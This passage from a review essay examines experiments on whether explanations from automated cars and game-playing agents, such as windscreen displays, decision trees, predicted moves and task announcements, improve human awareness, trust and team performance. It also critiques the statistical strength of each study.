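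*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder problem, in which the car fails to respond to a hazard and gives no warning. The car's own estimates would look normal, as with the unrecognised lorry in the previous section, so the researchers instead displayed what the car had detected so that drivers could notice any hazard it had missed.

They put 48 drivers in a moving simulator and assigned each to one of four displays on the windscreen:

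- no extra information
- coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected
- a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds
- both the boxes and the line

Each driver encountered six hazards. Three were in plain view, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked car. When the car failed, no alarm sounded. The hazard had no box, the planned path ran straight through it, or both.

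| | Boxes | Planned path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported situation awareness, compared with no display | higher by 0.61 points, on a scale with an average of 5.2 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Trust, compared with no display | no significant difference | higher by 15.5 points, on a scale with an average of 45.7 | higher by 20.8 points |
| Successful takeovers | no significant overall effect of display | no significant overall effect of display | no significant overall effect of display |

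The planned path increased trust even though the drivers met a series of failures. The boxes improved awareness more than the path did, but adding the path to them reduced that benefit, possibly because it cluttered the windscreen.

Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events that the paper summarises, which left limited room for improvement. Lighting and the type of hazard had clear effects, with fewer successful takeovers at night and when the hazard began out of sight. The researchers calculated that, with 12 people per display, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so it could easily have missed a useful one.

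Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the displays helped by improving awareness. They used a *path analysis*, a statistical model of how one variable may affect another through a third. All three displays were associated with higher awareness, and higher awareness with more successful takeovers. The estimated indirect effects on takeover success, through awareness, were 0.43 for the boxes, 0.33 for the planned path and 0.21 for both, all statistically significant. The model also estimates each display's direct effect, which doesn't go through awareness. For the planned path this was −0.34, which cancels the indirect benefit. Adding the direct and indirect effects gives totals of about 0.44 for the boxes, −0.02 for the path and 0.19 for both, with wide margins of error.

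The evidence that awareness affected success is also weaker than the evidence that the displays affected awareness. The researchers assigned the displays, but they measured awareness with a questionnaire after each takeover or missed hazard. Someone who had just avoided a pedestrian would naturally remember having been alert. The paper acknowledges that knowing the outcome may have influenced the answers.

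Explanations may also help with some failures and not others. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Gao and colleagues used a simulator to test explanations during attacks on the car's driving system. In their preliminary results, the benefit appeared to vary with the type of attack.

### Smoother takeovers and fewer of them

An explanation can improve the quality of a driver's takeover without making her faster, so it helps to measure the two separately, as *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) does. In Level 3 driving, a person may look away from the road until the car asks her to take control, so she usually doesn't have to notice the problem herself. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a published dataset with a summary of its results, compares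 an explanatory display with a basic one in this kind of driving. In a simulator experiment with 64 people, the explanatory display did not significantly shorten takeover times, but drivers steered more steadily with it, with 58% less variation in steering angle and 46% less in the car's sideways speed.

Trust and perceived safety also rose, by more than 1.4 standard deviations. The dataset's description suggests that the display may have led to more appropriate trust, but higher trust is appropriate only if the car is reliable. To tell whether trust became more appropriate, researchers would have to compare how drivers behave when the car is reliable and when it isn't.

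Researchers also need to count needless takeovers. Wang and colleagues classed takeovers outside the hazard periods as errors, but their main performance measures were success and timing during the hazards. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that drivers switched off the automation on their own initiative less often when the car shared its awareness of the situation, and that they took no longer to respond when they had to take over. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* describes a similar finding by Lee and colleagues as an improvement in safety. Fewer takeovers improve safety only if the ones drivers gave up were mostly needless. In the earlier worked example, each necessary takeover the supervisor missed harmed the team twice as much as a needless one.

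## Building a house with an explained agent in Minecraft

A person working alongside an agent has to keep adjusting to what it does, while a driver watching an automated car only has to decide whether to take over. Paleja and colleagues studied this kind of teamwork in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with them. In their first experiment, 48 people watched recordings of a person and an agent building a house and answered questions about them. In the second, 30 people built the house with the agent themselves. The explanations improved people's understanding in the first experiment, but in the second they made some people faster and others slower.

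### The task and the agent

The house had four levels and almost 90 pieces, including wooden planks, stone, stairs, doors and fencing. The agent could chop wood, mine stone and make planks, sticks and tools, but only the person could build. She could gather materials too, and the agent left its spare materials in a chest for her to collect. She could not send it messages, but she could see its view of the game in a corner of her screen.

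To finish quickly, she had to know what the agent was about to bring. If she went to chop birch while the agent was already chopping it, she wasted time she could have spent building.

The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand as two small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes. The agent used the first tree to infer what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood. It used the second to choose its next action, based on that inference and the state of the game. The agent switched to a new version of the second tree in each of five phases of the build. After a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers adjusted the trees to make the agent highly cooperative.

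They compared three displays:

- Nothing beyond the two views of the game.
- A status phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood", which gave the tree's current output without the reasons for it.
- The full tree, with the branch the agent was following highlighted.

### Stopping the game to ask questions

Each of the 48 viewers watched three recordings of about ten minutes, one with each display, in random order. The recording stopped every two minutes for questions about all three levels of situation awareness. This method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, normally hides the screen during the questions so that people have to answer from memory.

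| Level | A typical question | Status phrase, compared with nothing | Full tree, compared with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How much wood is in the chest? | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Comprehension | Does the robot consider the wood in the chest when it makes a decision? | Better | Better |
| Projection | What will the robot do next if the human repeats her current action? | No detectable difference | Better |

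The tree also improved comprehension more than the phrase did. Perception probably didn't change because everyone could already see both players' views.

The paper gives no effect sizes, but its test statistics allow rough estimates. The choice of display accounted for about 8% of the variation in projection scores that remained after removing differences between people. The effect on comprehension was clearer, at about 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how consistently the displays ranked in the same order for different people.

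Many of the questions were about facts shown in the tree, such as what had to be true for the robot to craft a pickaxe. A viewer who had read the right branch could answer that from memory, while someone without the tree had to work out the rule from a few minutes of play. The experiment therefore shows that people absorbed the explanation, but it is weaker evidence that they could use it.

The viewers also had no other task. A builder has to read the same tree while collecting stone and placing planks, so she may understand less of it.

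### Building with the agent

The 30 participants had all played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each first built the house alone, with the agent standing idle, and then built it three more times with the agent's help, once with each display. The researchers told them they would work with three different agents, although the policy was the same every time. Before each build, participants watched a short video about the display. Before using the tree, they also answered questions to check that they could read it.

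Half of the participants saw displays of both of the agent's trees. The other half saw only how the agent chose its actions, not its guess about what the participant was doing. The researchers measured how long each team took to finish.

The times from the solo builds fell into two clusters. The researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices, although even the novices knew the game. They then analysed the two groups separately:

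- Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with no explanation. The full tree gave them no measurable benefit, and they were slower with it than with the phrase.
- Experts took longer when they had an explanation than when they had none.
- Experts were also slower when the display covered both trees than when it covered only the agent's choice of action. Novices showed no such difference.

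Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the average building times, so we can't tell whether the differences were seconds or minutes. The test statistics imply that the display accounted for about 30% of the variation in novices' times, after setting aside differences between people, and that having an explanation accounted for about 12% of the corresponding variation among experts. Both figures may be too high, because statistically significant effects in small samples tend to be overestimated.

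### How firm is the split between novices and experts?

The researchers separated the two groups after looking at the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. They had also collected information on age, gaming experience and personality, and could have divided people by any of these instead. The paper does not report whether the displays affected building times across all 30 people.

Two points support splitting participants by how fast they built alone. They did the solo build before anyone saw an explanation, so the displays could not have influenced who counted as an expert. Solo speed was also strongly related to how fast people built with the agent, accounting for nearly half of the remaining variation in the researchers' analysis.

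The individual results are not very strong. The probability of seeing differences at least this large by chance is about 2% for the displays among novices, 4% for explanations among experts and 4% for the amount of policy information among experts. Each is below the usual 5% limit, but the researchers ran four tests, one for the display and one for the amount of information in each group. A standard correction for four tests lowers the limit to 1.25%, and none of the results meets it.

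The evidence is therefore suggestive, but it would be more convincing if a new experiment sorted people by solo speed in advance and found the same pattern.

### Does reading the explanation slow experts down?

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts lost more time attending to the explanations than they saved by understanding the agent better. The cooperative agent already behaved roughly as experts would expect, so they had little to learn, like several players in the block-finding game.

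A hypothetical example shows how this account could explain the whole pattern. A builder looks at the display 40 times, taking 1 second each time to read a phrase or 4 seconds to read a tree.

| | Time saved by better coordination | Time spent reading | Effect on finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with the phrase | 100 seconds | 40 seconds | 60 seconds faster |
| Novice with the tree | 150 seconds | 160 seconds | 10 seconds slower |
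| Expert with the phrase | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 20 seconds slower |
| Expert with the tree | 30 seconds | 160 seconds | 130 seconds slower |

The tree gives both people more information than the phrase, but it takes too long to read. The novice benefits from the phrase because she has more to learn about coordinating with the agent.

If this account is right, the tree should slow experts more than the phrase does. The paper doesn't report that comparison, because its test groups the two displays together and compares them with giving no explanation. The closest evidence is that experts were slower when the display covered both trees, which fits the account. But the two groups of experts were small, so differences in skill may have contributed. The extra information should also have slowed novices, but it made no detectable difference to them.

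The participants' workload reports don't support the account either. After each build, they filled in a standard questionnaire on mental demand, effort and similar burdens, and their answers did not differ significantly between the displays or between the two amounts of information. With only 30 people, the study could have missed a modest increase in workload. Reading for a few seconds at a time could also slow someone down without feeling like hard work.

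Experts might also have slowed down because they gave up a fast routine for a slower one to influence the agent's actions. Those actions depended partly on what the person was doing, so someone who understood the tree could steer the agent by changing her own activity. The researchers mention that participants were free to provoke the agent to understand it, but they don't report how often anyone did.

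Researchers could separate these possible causes by tracking where people look. They could also let people study the tree before the build and then hide it, so that people know what it contains but can't read it while building. If experts were still slower, reading during the build could not be the cause. A display of the same size with irrelevant text would test the opposite case, in which people spend time reading but learn nothing about the agent.

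The status phrase may even have saved novices some attention, since reading "Chop Birch Wood" is quicker than watching the agent's view of the game to work out what it was doing.

Whatever slowed the experts, the experiment cannot show whether explanations would help them supervise an agent that makes mistakes. This agent was designed to cooperate, and nobody had to decide when to stop or correct it. If it had sometimes delivered the wrong stone, seeing its rules might have helped experts much more.

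The second experiment did not measure situation awareness, because stopping the game to ask questions could have disrupted the building. The researchers used the 48 viewers' results as a guide to what the builders understood. But if experts were too busy to read the tree, it may have distracted them without improving their understanding.

### Higher ratings for the same agent

Participants rated the agent as more intelligent when they could see its tree than when they had no explanation. They also felt closer to it, described it as a better teammate and thought they worked together better. The tree also increased trust among people who saw only how the agent chose its actions.

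These ratings did not match the building times. Novices were not measurably faster with the tree than with no explanation, and experts were slower with explanations. The agent was equally intelligent in all three builds because its policy never changed, though participants believed they were judging different agents. As in Tambwekar and Gombolay's motorway experiment, a developer relying on ratings could have chosen a less helpful display.

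### Letting people edit the policy

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people change an agent's policy as well as look at it. They used a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a score and try to prepare and deliver as many soups as possible in a fixed time. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played four games with an agent in each of two kitchens.

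In the first kitchen, a barrier separated the two cooks, so they had to pass ingredients and dishes across it. In the second, each could work alone, but a soup that mixed onions and tomatoes earned 50 points, while a soup with one ingredient earned 30. The cooks could make mixed soups by passing ingredients over a central counter.

Four groups started with the same agent in each kitchen. Its policy was a decision tree, this time learned through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a tree with 256 endpoints and then removed branches the agent could never reach, for instance because an earlier question had already settled the answer. This left two endpoints in the first kitchen and three in the second. Each endpoint gave the probabilities of different actions, such as fetching an onion. People who saw the tree therefore saw the agent's actual policy, not an approximation.

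| Group | Agent's policy | Could people see it between games? | How could it change between games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | Yes | The person edited it |
| Retraining | Tree | Yes | A program retrained it for five minutes, using the person's recent play |
| Viewing only | Tree | Yes | It stayed the same |
| Hidden tree | Tree | No | It stayed the same |
| Opaque agent | Neural network | No | It stayed the same |

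People in the editing group could add, remove or change the tree's questions, and change the actions and their probabilities. They could expand the tree to 16 endpoints and take as long as they liked.

Seeing the tree made no measurable difference to the team's score. The viewing-only and hidden-tree groups had the same agent, so comparing them is the experiment's fairest test of the explanation's effect. With ten people per group, this comparison could reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations.

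Reading time cannot explain this result, because people studied the tree between games. They may have had little to learn from it, because a tree with two endpoints contains only one decision and people could also discover the agent's habits by playing. Paleja (2023), *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Human-Robot Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis that describes the same experiment, reports that several people who couldn't see a policy mentioned getting to know the agent by trial and error.

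Editing helped in the second kitchen, where the editing group had higher best scores than the retraining, viewing-only and hidden-tree groups. Best scores slightly favour any group whose agent keeps changing, since someone who tries four different policies has a better chance of one unusually good game. But the editing group also improved significantly from the first game to the fourth, and it beat the viewing-only group in the fourth game, when everyone was trying for their highest score. Editing brought no significant gain in the first kitchen.

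Someone who can edit a poor policy can make the agent pass her the tomatoes she needs, but someone who can only see the policy has to work around it. According to Paleja, one participant who couldn't get the AI to do what they wanted decided to adapt to it instead. So the gain from editing is weak evidence that a better mental model helps a person work with an agent whose policy stays the same. The editors still needed to understand the tree to improve it, and in the second kitchen, people who knew more about decision trees improved more over the four games.

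Editing also takes effort that the team's score doesn't measure. Sessions lasted 71 minutes on average but varied widely, which the researchers attribute partly to the work of understanding and changing policies. That work could be worthwhile if a person used the same agent for months, but it is a lot for four short games. Some people also found the editing tool hard to use. Its usability score averaged about 58, with individual ratings ranging from below 35 to above 75.

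### Why the opaque agent did better

In the first kitchen, people who played with the opaque agent had higher best scores than all four groups with a tree. In the second, they had higher best scores than every group except the editing group, whose scores were not significantly different from theirs.

The opaque agent was better before anyone played with it. The researchers had tested the agents with the simulated partners used in training:

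| | Tree agent | Opaque agent |
|---|---|---|
| First kitchen | 315 points | 403 points |
| Second kitchen | 171 points | 295 points |

Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that this confounds the comparison. The agents' training also differed. The tree agent trained with one partner, while the opaque agent trained with 96 partners of varying skill, which was meant to prepare it for different people. People scored more with a stronger agent they couldn't inspect than with a weaker one they could. To test whether transparency itself helps or hurts, researchers would need to compare agents that start out equally good.

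A designer may still face this choice if small trees are harder to train. The opaque agent led the tree agent by 88 points in the first kitchen and 124 in the second, so an explanation or an editing tool would have to add a lot to close that gap. The editing group appears to have closed much of it in the second kitchen, although finding no significant difference between groups of ten doesn't show that they were equal.

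Even the opaque agent had not learned to collaborate well. The researchers wrote two simple sets of rules for the second kitchen and had a pair of agents follow each. The pair scored 306 points with rules that had each agent work alone and 408 with rules that had them share ingredients. No group of people came close to 408. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the opaque agent learned to work alone because about a third of its training partners acted at random, which made relying on a partner a bad strategy.

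An explanation cannot make such an agent better at sharing. A person might learn from it that waiting for a tomato is pointless and save some time, but the team would still miss the points from mixed soups. Editing the agent could remove that limit, at least for people who know what to change. In the first kitchen, several editors beat the highest score that anyone achieved with the opaque agent in the third or fourth game. The editors' average score fell after the first game and began to recover by the fourth, so some early edits probably made the agent worse.

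Paleja argues that studies this short may miss the benefits of explanations, because people need time to build a mental model and a plan around it. The thesis also suggests that trees may be the wrong way to communicate during play, and that an agent should communicate less when it is behaving as expected or the person is busy. Under that approach, an expert in the Minecraft experiment might have seen no display for most of the build.

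## Showing a teammate's next moves or current task during play

In the Minecraft experiment, novices built faster with a short status phrase than with the agent's full decision tree. Other researchers tested similarly brief displays in Overcooked, the cooking game used in the editable-tree experiment. Arrows showing an agent's next three moves raised the team's score in four of five kitchens, but announcements of the agent's current task brought no measurable gain. In a different game, people did no better when they could see what the agent believed about their own goal.

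### The cooking game

In the usual research version of Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or use whatever is in front of them. The cooks can't stand on the same square, and if both try to enter one at the same moment, neither moves. They lose time when they block each other or both fetch the same item.

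*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced this version and used it to show that an agent can play very well with a copy of itself but much worse with a person. An agent trained through *self-play* practises only with its copy and can pick up habits that nobody else understands. Strouse (2021) reduced this problem in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* by using *fictitious co-play*, in which the agent practises with many other agents, including versions saved early in their training, when they still played badly. Agents trained this way scored higher with people than self-play agents did, and people preferred them.

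According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), several kinds of trained agent stop making progress when their human partner does something as simple as leaving plates on several counters. The agents may stand in a corner or repeatedly put down and pick up an onion.

### Drawing the next three moves

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a separate program to predict what a cooking agent would do next. The program needs no access to the agent's workings, so it can be used with an agent that offers no explanation of its own. They built it in four steps:

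1. They had the agent play with a copy of itself and with a range of other agents. They used three saved versions of each partner, which scored about 35%, 70% and 100% as much as its best version, so that the recordings would include weak partners as well as strong ones.
2. They recorded about 496,000 steps of play.
3. They trained the program to predict the agent's next three actions from the last ten steps of the game. It predicts each action separately, so nothing guarantees that the three make sense together.
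4. During play, they drew the predictions on the kitchen floor as a trail of arrows and icons.

The game ran at five steps a second, so three moves covered only 0.6 seconds. That leaves no time to plan, but a player may be able to stop or step aside. The arrows can also show which way the agent is going around a counter.

Eighty-seven people took part, in three groups. One group saw no predictions, another saw the program's predictions, and a third saw random ones without being told they were random. The researchers included the random group to check whether people would play better just because arrows were on the screen. Everyone played ten 80-second games, one with a self-play agent and one with a fictitious co-play agent in each of five kitchens. After the researchers removed a few broken games, 860 remained.

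| Kitchen | The challenge | Prediction accuracy with people, self-play agent | Prediction accuracy with people, co-play agent | Did the predictions raise scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Working in a narrow space | 82% | 87% | Yes |
| Double Rings | Choosing routes and dividing the work | 62% | 78% | Yes |
| Double Counters | Easier coordination, but costlier conflicts | 66% | 77% | Yes |
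| Matrix | Several reasonable ways to work together | 60% | 77% | Yes |
| Clear Division | A large kitchen with an obvious way to divide the work | 78% | 83% | No |

Random arrows did not noticeably improve play, so the benefit came from the predictions the arrows showed. The predictions helped with both agents, including the co-play agent, which was already the better partner.

The predictions helped in Matrix, where they were least accurate, but made no difference in Clear Division, where they were fairly accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't explain where they helped. Wang and colleagues watched recordings from Clear Division and found that most teams had one player fill the pots while the other served the soup. Their paths hardly crossed, so players already knew most of what the predictions could show them. The co-play agent had no advantage over the self-play agent there, which also suggests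 that the kitchen required little coordination.

In one of the researchers' examples from the other kitchens, an agent carrying soup could reach the serving point by two routes. The co-play agent chose the route that avoided the person, while the self-play agent chose the one where the person was in the way. Someone new to the agents could not have known which route each would take, but could see from the arrows which one to leave clear.

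The predictions were usually less accurate with people than with the programs used for testing. The paper reports this for eight of the ten combinations of kitchen and agent, but its table shows seven. People may have created situations that were missing from the recordings, and a person who blocks the agent also changes what it does next.

### Do the tests allow for repeated games?

For each agent, Wang and colleagues first compared the three groups using 430 games from all the kitchens. Nearly everyone played five of those games, but the test treats them as if they came from 430 different people. Because a good player tends to do well in every kitchen, the test makes the result look more certain than it is.

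The tests for individual kitchens avoid the problem of counting people more than once, because each person played each agent only once per kitchen. In these tests, the predictions still raised scores in the first four kitchens after correcting for multiple comparisons, so the main finding doesn't depend on the repeated counting.

However, the results from the four kitchens are not independent, because the same people played in every kitchen. Each group had only about 29 people, so the group with predictions could by chance have had better players, which would have raised its scores in several kitchens. The result in Clear Division is mild evidence against this, since better players would probably have done better there too.

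After each game, people rated how well they could predict their teammate's intentions. In the four kitchens where scores rose, these ratings were higher with the program's predictions than with random predictions or none. People also thought cooperation was more efficient with the program's predictions than with random ones, but not clearly more efficient than with no predictions.

These comparisons combine four ratings from each person. For the efficiency ratings, the test statistic was 2.44 with the self-play agent and 3.68 with the co-play agent, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2. If two ratings by the same person typically had a correlation of 0.5, the statistics would fall to about 1.5 and 2.3, and only the co-play result would exceed the threshold.

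The ratings also don't show whether people understood the agents better. Someone who can see the agent's next moves on the screen will naturally say she can predict it. Nobody played after the arrows were removed, so people may have followed them without learning how the agents behaved. Following the arrows can still help the team, but only while they are displayed.

### Announcing the agent's current task

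Wang and colleagues suggested that future displays could state an agent's current goal, so that people don't have to infer it from arrows. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tried this in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*. They used an agent that Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) designed in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*. The agent makes decisions at two levels. A manager chooses among 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and a worker chooses the moves that carry out the subtask.

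This makes it easy to generate an explanation, because the manager's choice is already something a person can understand. But eight students who tried an early version found a continuous stream of choices overwhelming. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore limited announcements to four occasions:

- The person was in the agent's way, or close to it.
- The agent had chosen a subtask the team needed urgently, such as adding the last onion to a pot.
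- The agent had travelled a certain distance since its last announcement.
- The manager had switched to a different subtask.

At least six seconds passed between announcements. Fourteen people saw them as text in a bar at the bottom of the screen, 10 heard the same words in a computer-generated voice, and 14 received none. Each person played four 80-second games in a kitchen with a central counter, where the cooks had to move around each other or pass items across it.

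The average score was 125 without announcements and 114 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). Text and voice announcements produced similar scores (113 and 116) and similar ratings of mental effort. Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the announcements until later games. One noticed them only in the last game, which was also their best.

### Why the agent breaks its announcements

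The manager chooses a subtask again at every step. The game ran at ten steps a second, so the manager made 60 choices in the required six seconds between announcements. It has no plan and no memory of past announcements. The agent can accurately announce "Now I'll pick up an onion", but if the person moves towards the onions a fraction of a second later, the manager may choose a dish instead.

Even a small chance of switching subtasks at each step adds up. If the manager has a 98% chance of keeping its current subtask from one step to the next, it will keep it for three steps 94% of the time. If fetching an onion takes three seconds, or 30 steps, it will keep the subtask for the whole trip only 55% of the time. Nearly half of its announcements would then turn out to be wrong, although each was an accurate report of the agent's policy.

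One participant in the text group told Fernandes and Sardinha that, in the last two games, the agent often announced one task and then did another. The participant learned to watch the agent's actions and discount its announcements, which was sensible but defeated the purpose of the announcements.

One remedy is to make the manager finish each subtask before it chooses another, but that could make the agent play worse. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues let the manager choose at every step because this improved performance within their computing budget. An agent that commits to fetching an onion may also keep going after the person has brought one. Fernandes and Sardinha recommend a manager that commits for more than one step, and a model of the person so that the agent can respond to what she is doing. A simpler change would be to use recordings of past games to find which choices usually last,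 and announce only those.

People who heard the announcements felt less of a bond with the agent. They rated the bond 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for people who read the announcements and 4.7 for people who received none. Fernandes and Sardinha think that a spoken announcement sounds like a commitment from a partner, so people are more disappointed when the agent does something else. Text is easier to miss, and an agent that announces nothing makes no commitment.

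The agent's failure to do what it announced is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The paper doesn't report how often the agent did what it had announced, and no group heard announcements from an agent that always kept them. Some people may have disliked the voice, which varied with the browser and operating system. The difference remained significant after a strict correction for testing 13 scales, but only ten people heard the voice. In a three-page conference version of the study, Fernandes and Sardinha reported no significant differences on any of these scales, and the full paper doesn't explain the change.

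### What 38 people can and cannot show

The experiment could reliably detect only large effects on the score, of at least 0.86 standard deviations. The average score was 11 points lower with the announcements, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The announcements may therefore have lowered the score by as much as 25 points, more than the value of one soup, or raised it by up to about 4. They are unlikely to have helped substantially over these four games, but they may have done real harm.

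People with announcements improved faster, by 9.3 points a game compared with 4.6 (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that announcements may help people adapt to the agent. But people who start with lower scores have more room to improve. If the reported scores are averages over all four games and improvement was steady, the figures imply roughly this:

| | No announcements | Announcements |
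|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 114 |
| Improvement from one game to the next | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Implied score in the first game | 118 | 100 |
| Implied score in the fourth game | 132 | 128 |

On these figures, people with announcements began about 18 points behind and nearly caught up by the end. The announcements may have distracted the players until they got used to them or learned to ignore them. The group may also have included more slow starters by chance. It would take more games to find out whether they would overtake the others.

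The evidence for faster improvement is also fragile. The conference version reported an improvement of 5.4 points a game without announcements, with p = 0.158 for the comparison. Its statistics imply that it left out one person, and the averages suggest that this was someone in the silent group whose scores fell by about 6 points a game. Including this person apparently lowered the p-value from 0.158 to 0.087.

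Most of the 38 participants were also keen gamers, rating their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Their lower scores fit the pattern in the Minecraft experiment, where experts were slower with explanations. We can learn little from either result about how beginners would do with these announcements.

### Messages from a language-model teammate

An agent that can write its own messages doesn't necessarily do better. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers with an agent built on the language model GPT-4o mini. Depending on the group, only the agent could send messages, only the person could, both could, or neither could. The agent's messages were under ten words long and described its plans or what the team needed.

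Everyone played with two versions of the agent. One regularly inferred the person's habits and plans from her play, and the other did not. The scores are averages of each person's best game out of three:

| Who could send messages | Agent without inferences about the person | Agent with inferences about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |
| Only the agent | 169 | 170 |
| Only the person | 176 | 169 |
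| Both | 164 | 165 |

Zhang and colleagues report that communication affected scores overall and that teams did best without messages. The first two rows give the closest comparison to the Fernandes and Sardinha experiment. Scores were 9 to 11 points lower with the agent's messages, but with 17 or 18 people in each group, the margin of error is about 16 points. Most people who received messages said the messages were hard to follow during play and that they watched what the agent did instead. A few found the messages useful for avoiding work the agent was already doing.

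The agent's inferences about its partner did not measurably change the scores when it played with people, although they had helped when the partner was scripted. People still felt that the version that made these inferences understood them better, though they did not know which version was which.

### Showing what the agent believes about the person

If an agent acts on its beliefs about what a person wants, showing her those beliefs might let her spot and correct a misunderstanding. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this with 279 people in a game about fetching tools. The person walked to one of four work stations, and the agent had to bring the right tool without being told which station she had chosen. The team did better the fewer steps the agent took to bring her the tool.

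The agent inferred the destination from her movements. Each time she moved away from a station, it multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. It headed for a tool once a station's probability passed 95%. For example, if two stations are equally likely, one step away from the first raises the second to about 95.2%, just enough for the agent to act. When several stations were tied, it moved in a direction that suited all of them, or waited if there was none.

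One group could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, another could see them by pressing a button, and the third couldn't see them. Each person played four scenarios three times.

The groups took almost the same number of steps (p = 0.965) and a similar amount of time. Each group had about 93 people, so the study would probably have detected a difference in steps of half a standard deviation. This makes it much stronger evidence against a sizeable benefit than the experiment with 38 people.

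Satisfaction scores did not differ significantly either (p = 0.11), although the paper's title says that sharing beliefs improves how people perceive the collaboration. That claim is based on people's written comments, which Amitai and colleagues sorted into themes using ChatGPT before one of the researchers checked the results. Of the people who couldn't see the agent's beliefs, 36% expressed confusion about its behaviour, while 49% of those who could always see them described deliberately trying to influence the agent. These comments suggest that the display changed how people thought about the agent, but the two percentages measure different things and can't be compared directly.

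The display may have shown people little that they couldn't work out themselves. A person already knew her own destination and could see whether the agent was coming with the right tool. She could also try a different path when she repeated the scenario. Amitai and colleagues suggest that interpreting the display may also have caused brief overload, though workload ratings were similar in all three groups.

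Team scores can also miss changes in how people play. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes Overcooked games in which the agent could do most of the work alone. People took over more of the serving, but the total score hardly changed. The researchers suspect that people were still learning and that the agent's ability hid their progress. People might also understand such an agent better, and act on that understanding, without changing the score.

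### When a forecast is worth more than a status report

The benefit of either display depends on how much it improves on the person's own guess about what the agent will do. If she always acts on the display, the average time it saves is

(q − g) × L − r

where q is the chance that the display leads her to the right expectation, g is the chance that she would have guessed correctly without it, L is the time lost when she is wrong, and r is the time it takes to read. The invented examples below set L at 4 seconds and leave out reading time.

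| What she needs to know | Display | Her own guess is right | Display is right | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two routes the agent will take | Arrows | 50% | 80% | 1.2 seconds |
| Which of two routes the agent will take | "I'll serve the soup" | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Which route, when the work divides obviously | Arrows | 95% | 80% | −0.6 seconds |
| Whether the agent will fetch an onion or a dish | Arrows, before the paths separate | 50% | 50% | 0 |
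| Whether the agent will fetch an onion or a dish | Announcement from an agent that usually keeps its task | 50% | 90% | 1.6 seconds |
| Whether the agent will fetch an onion or a dish | Announcement from an agent that often switches | 50% | 55% | 0.2 seconds |

A forecast of the agent's next moves is more useful when the cooks might collide and the agent has more than one reasonable route. Telling the human player that the agent will serve the soup doesn't help her choose which way to walk. In a kitchen where the agent's route is obvious, arrows that sometimes show the wrong move would mislead a player who followed them against her better judgement, though most people would probably ignore them.

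A status report is more useful for dividing up the work, if the agent stays on its task long enough. In Minecraft, a novice who read that the agent was chopping birch could do something else. Such a message is much less useful from an AI cook that may change tasks ten times a second.

No experiment has compared the two displays with the same agent and kitchen. The arrows appeared where people were already looking, while the text announcements were at the bottom of the screen. The game with arrows also ran at half the speed of the game with announcements. The experiment with announcements was smaller, with 38 participants compared with 87. These differences could explain some of the contrast in results. Researchers could test this by drawing either the next moves or the current subtask beside the same agent.

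The length of the forecast matters more when a person may have to take control. Stepping out of a cook's way may take a fraction of a second, but drivers needed 2.72 seconds on average to take over an automated car. Nearly 14 moves would pass in that time in the game with arrows, where the program predicted only the next three.

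## Supervising unmanned vehicles and working in simulated rescue crews

Players in the cooking games had a fraction of a second to use an explanation. An operator directing several unmanned vehicles (UxVs) can have longer, because she may choose a plan before the vehicles set off. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) found that operators chose better when an agent gave reasons for its plans, and that they took no longer to decide. In experiments with simulated rescue crews, explanations improved people's predictions or their opinion of the agent, but no experiment found a measurable gain in what the crew achieved.

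### Choosing between an agent's plans

Participants in the vehicle experiment played an operator in charge of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. Before each mission they received four intelligence messages, two of which mattered. An agent then proposed two plans, a top recommendation and an alternative, and the participant chose between them.

Each operator completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. In three of every eight missions, the agent's top recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's wishes or the latest intelligence. An operator who always accepted the top recommendation would have been right in the other five.

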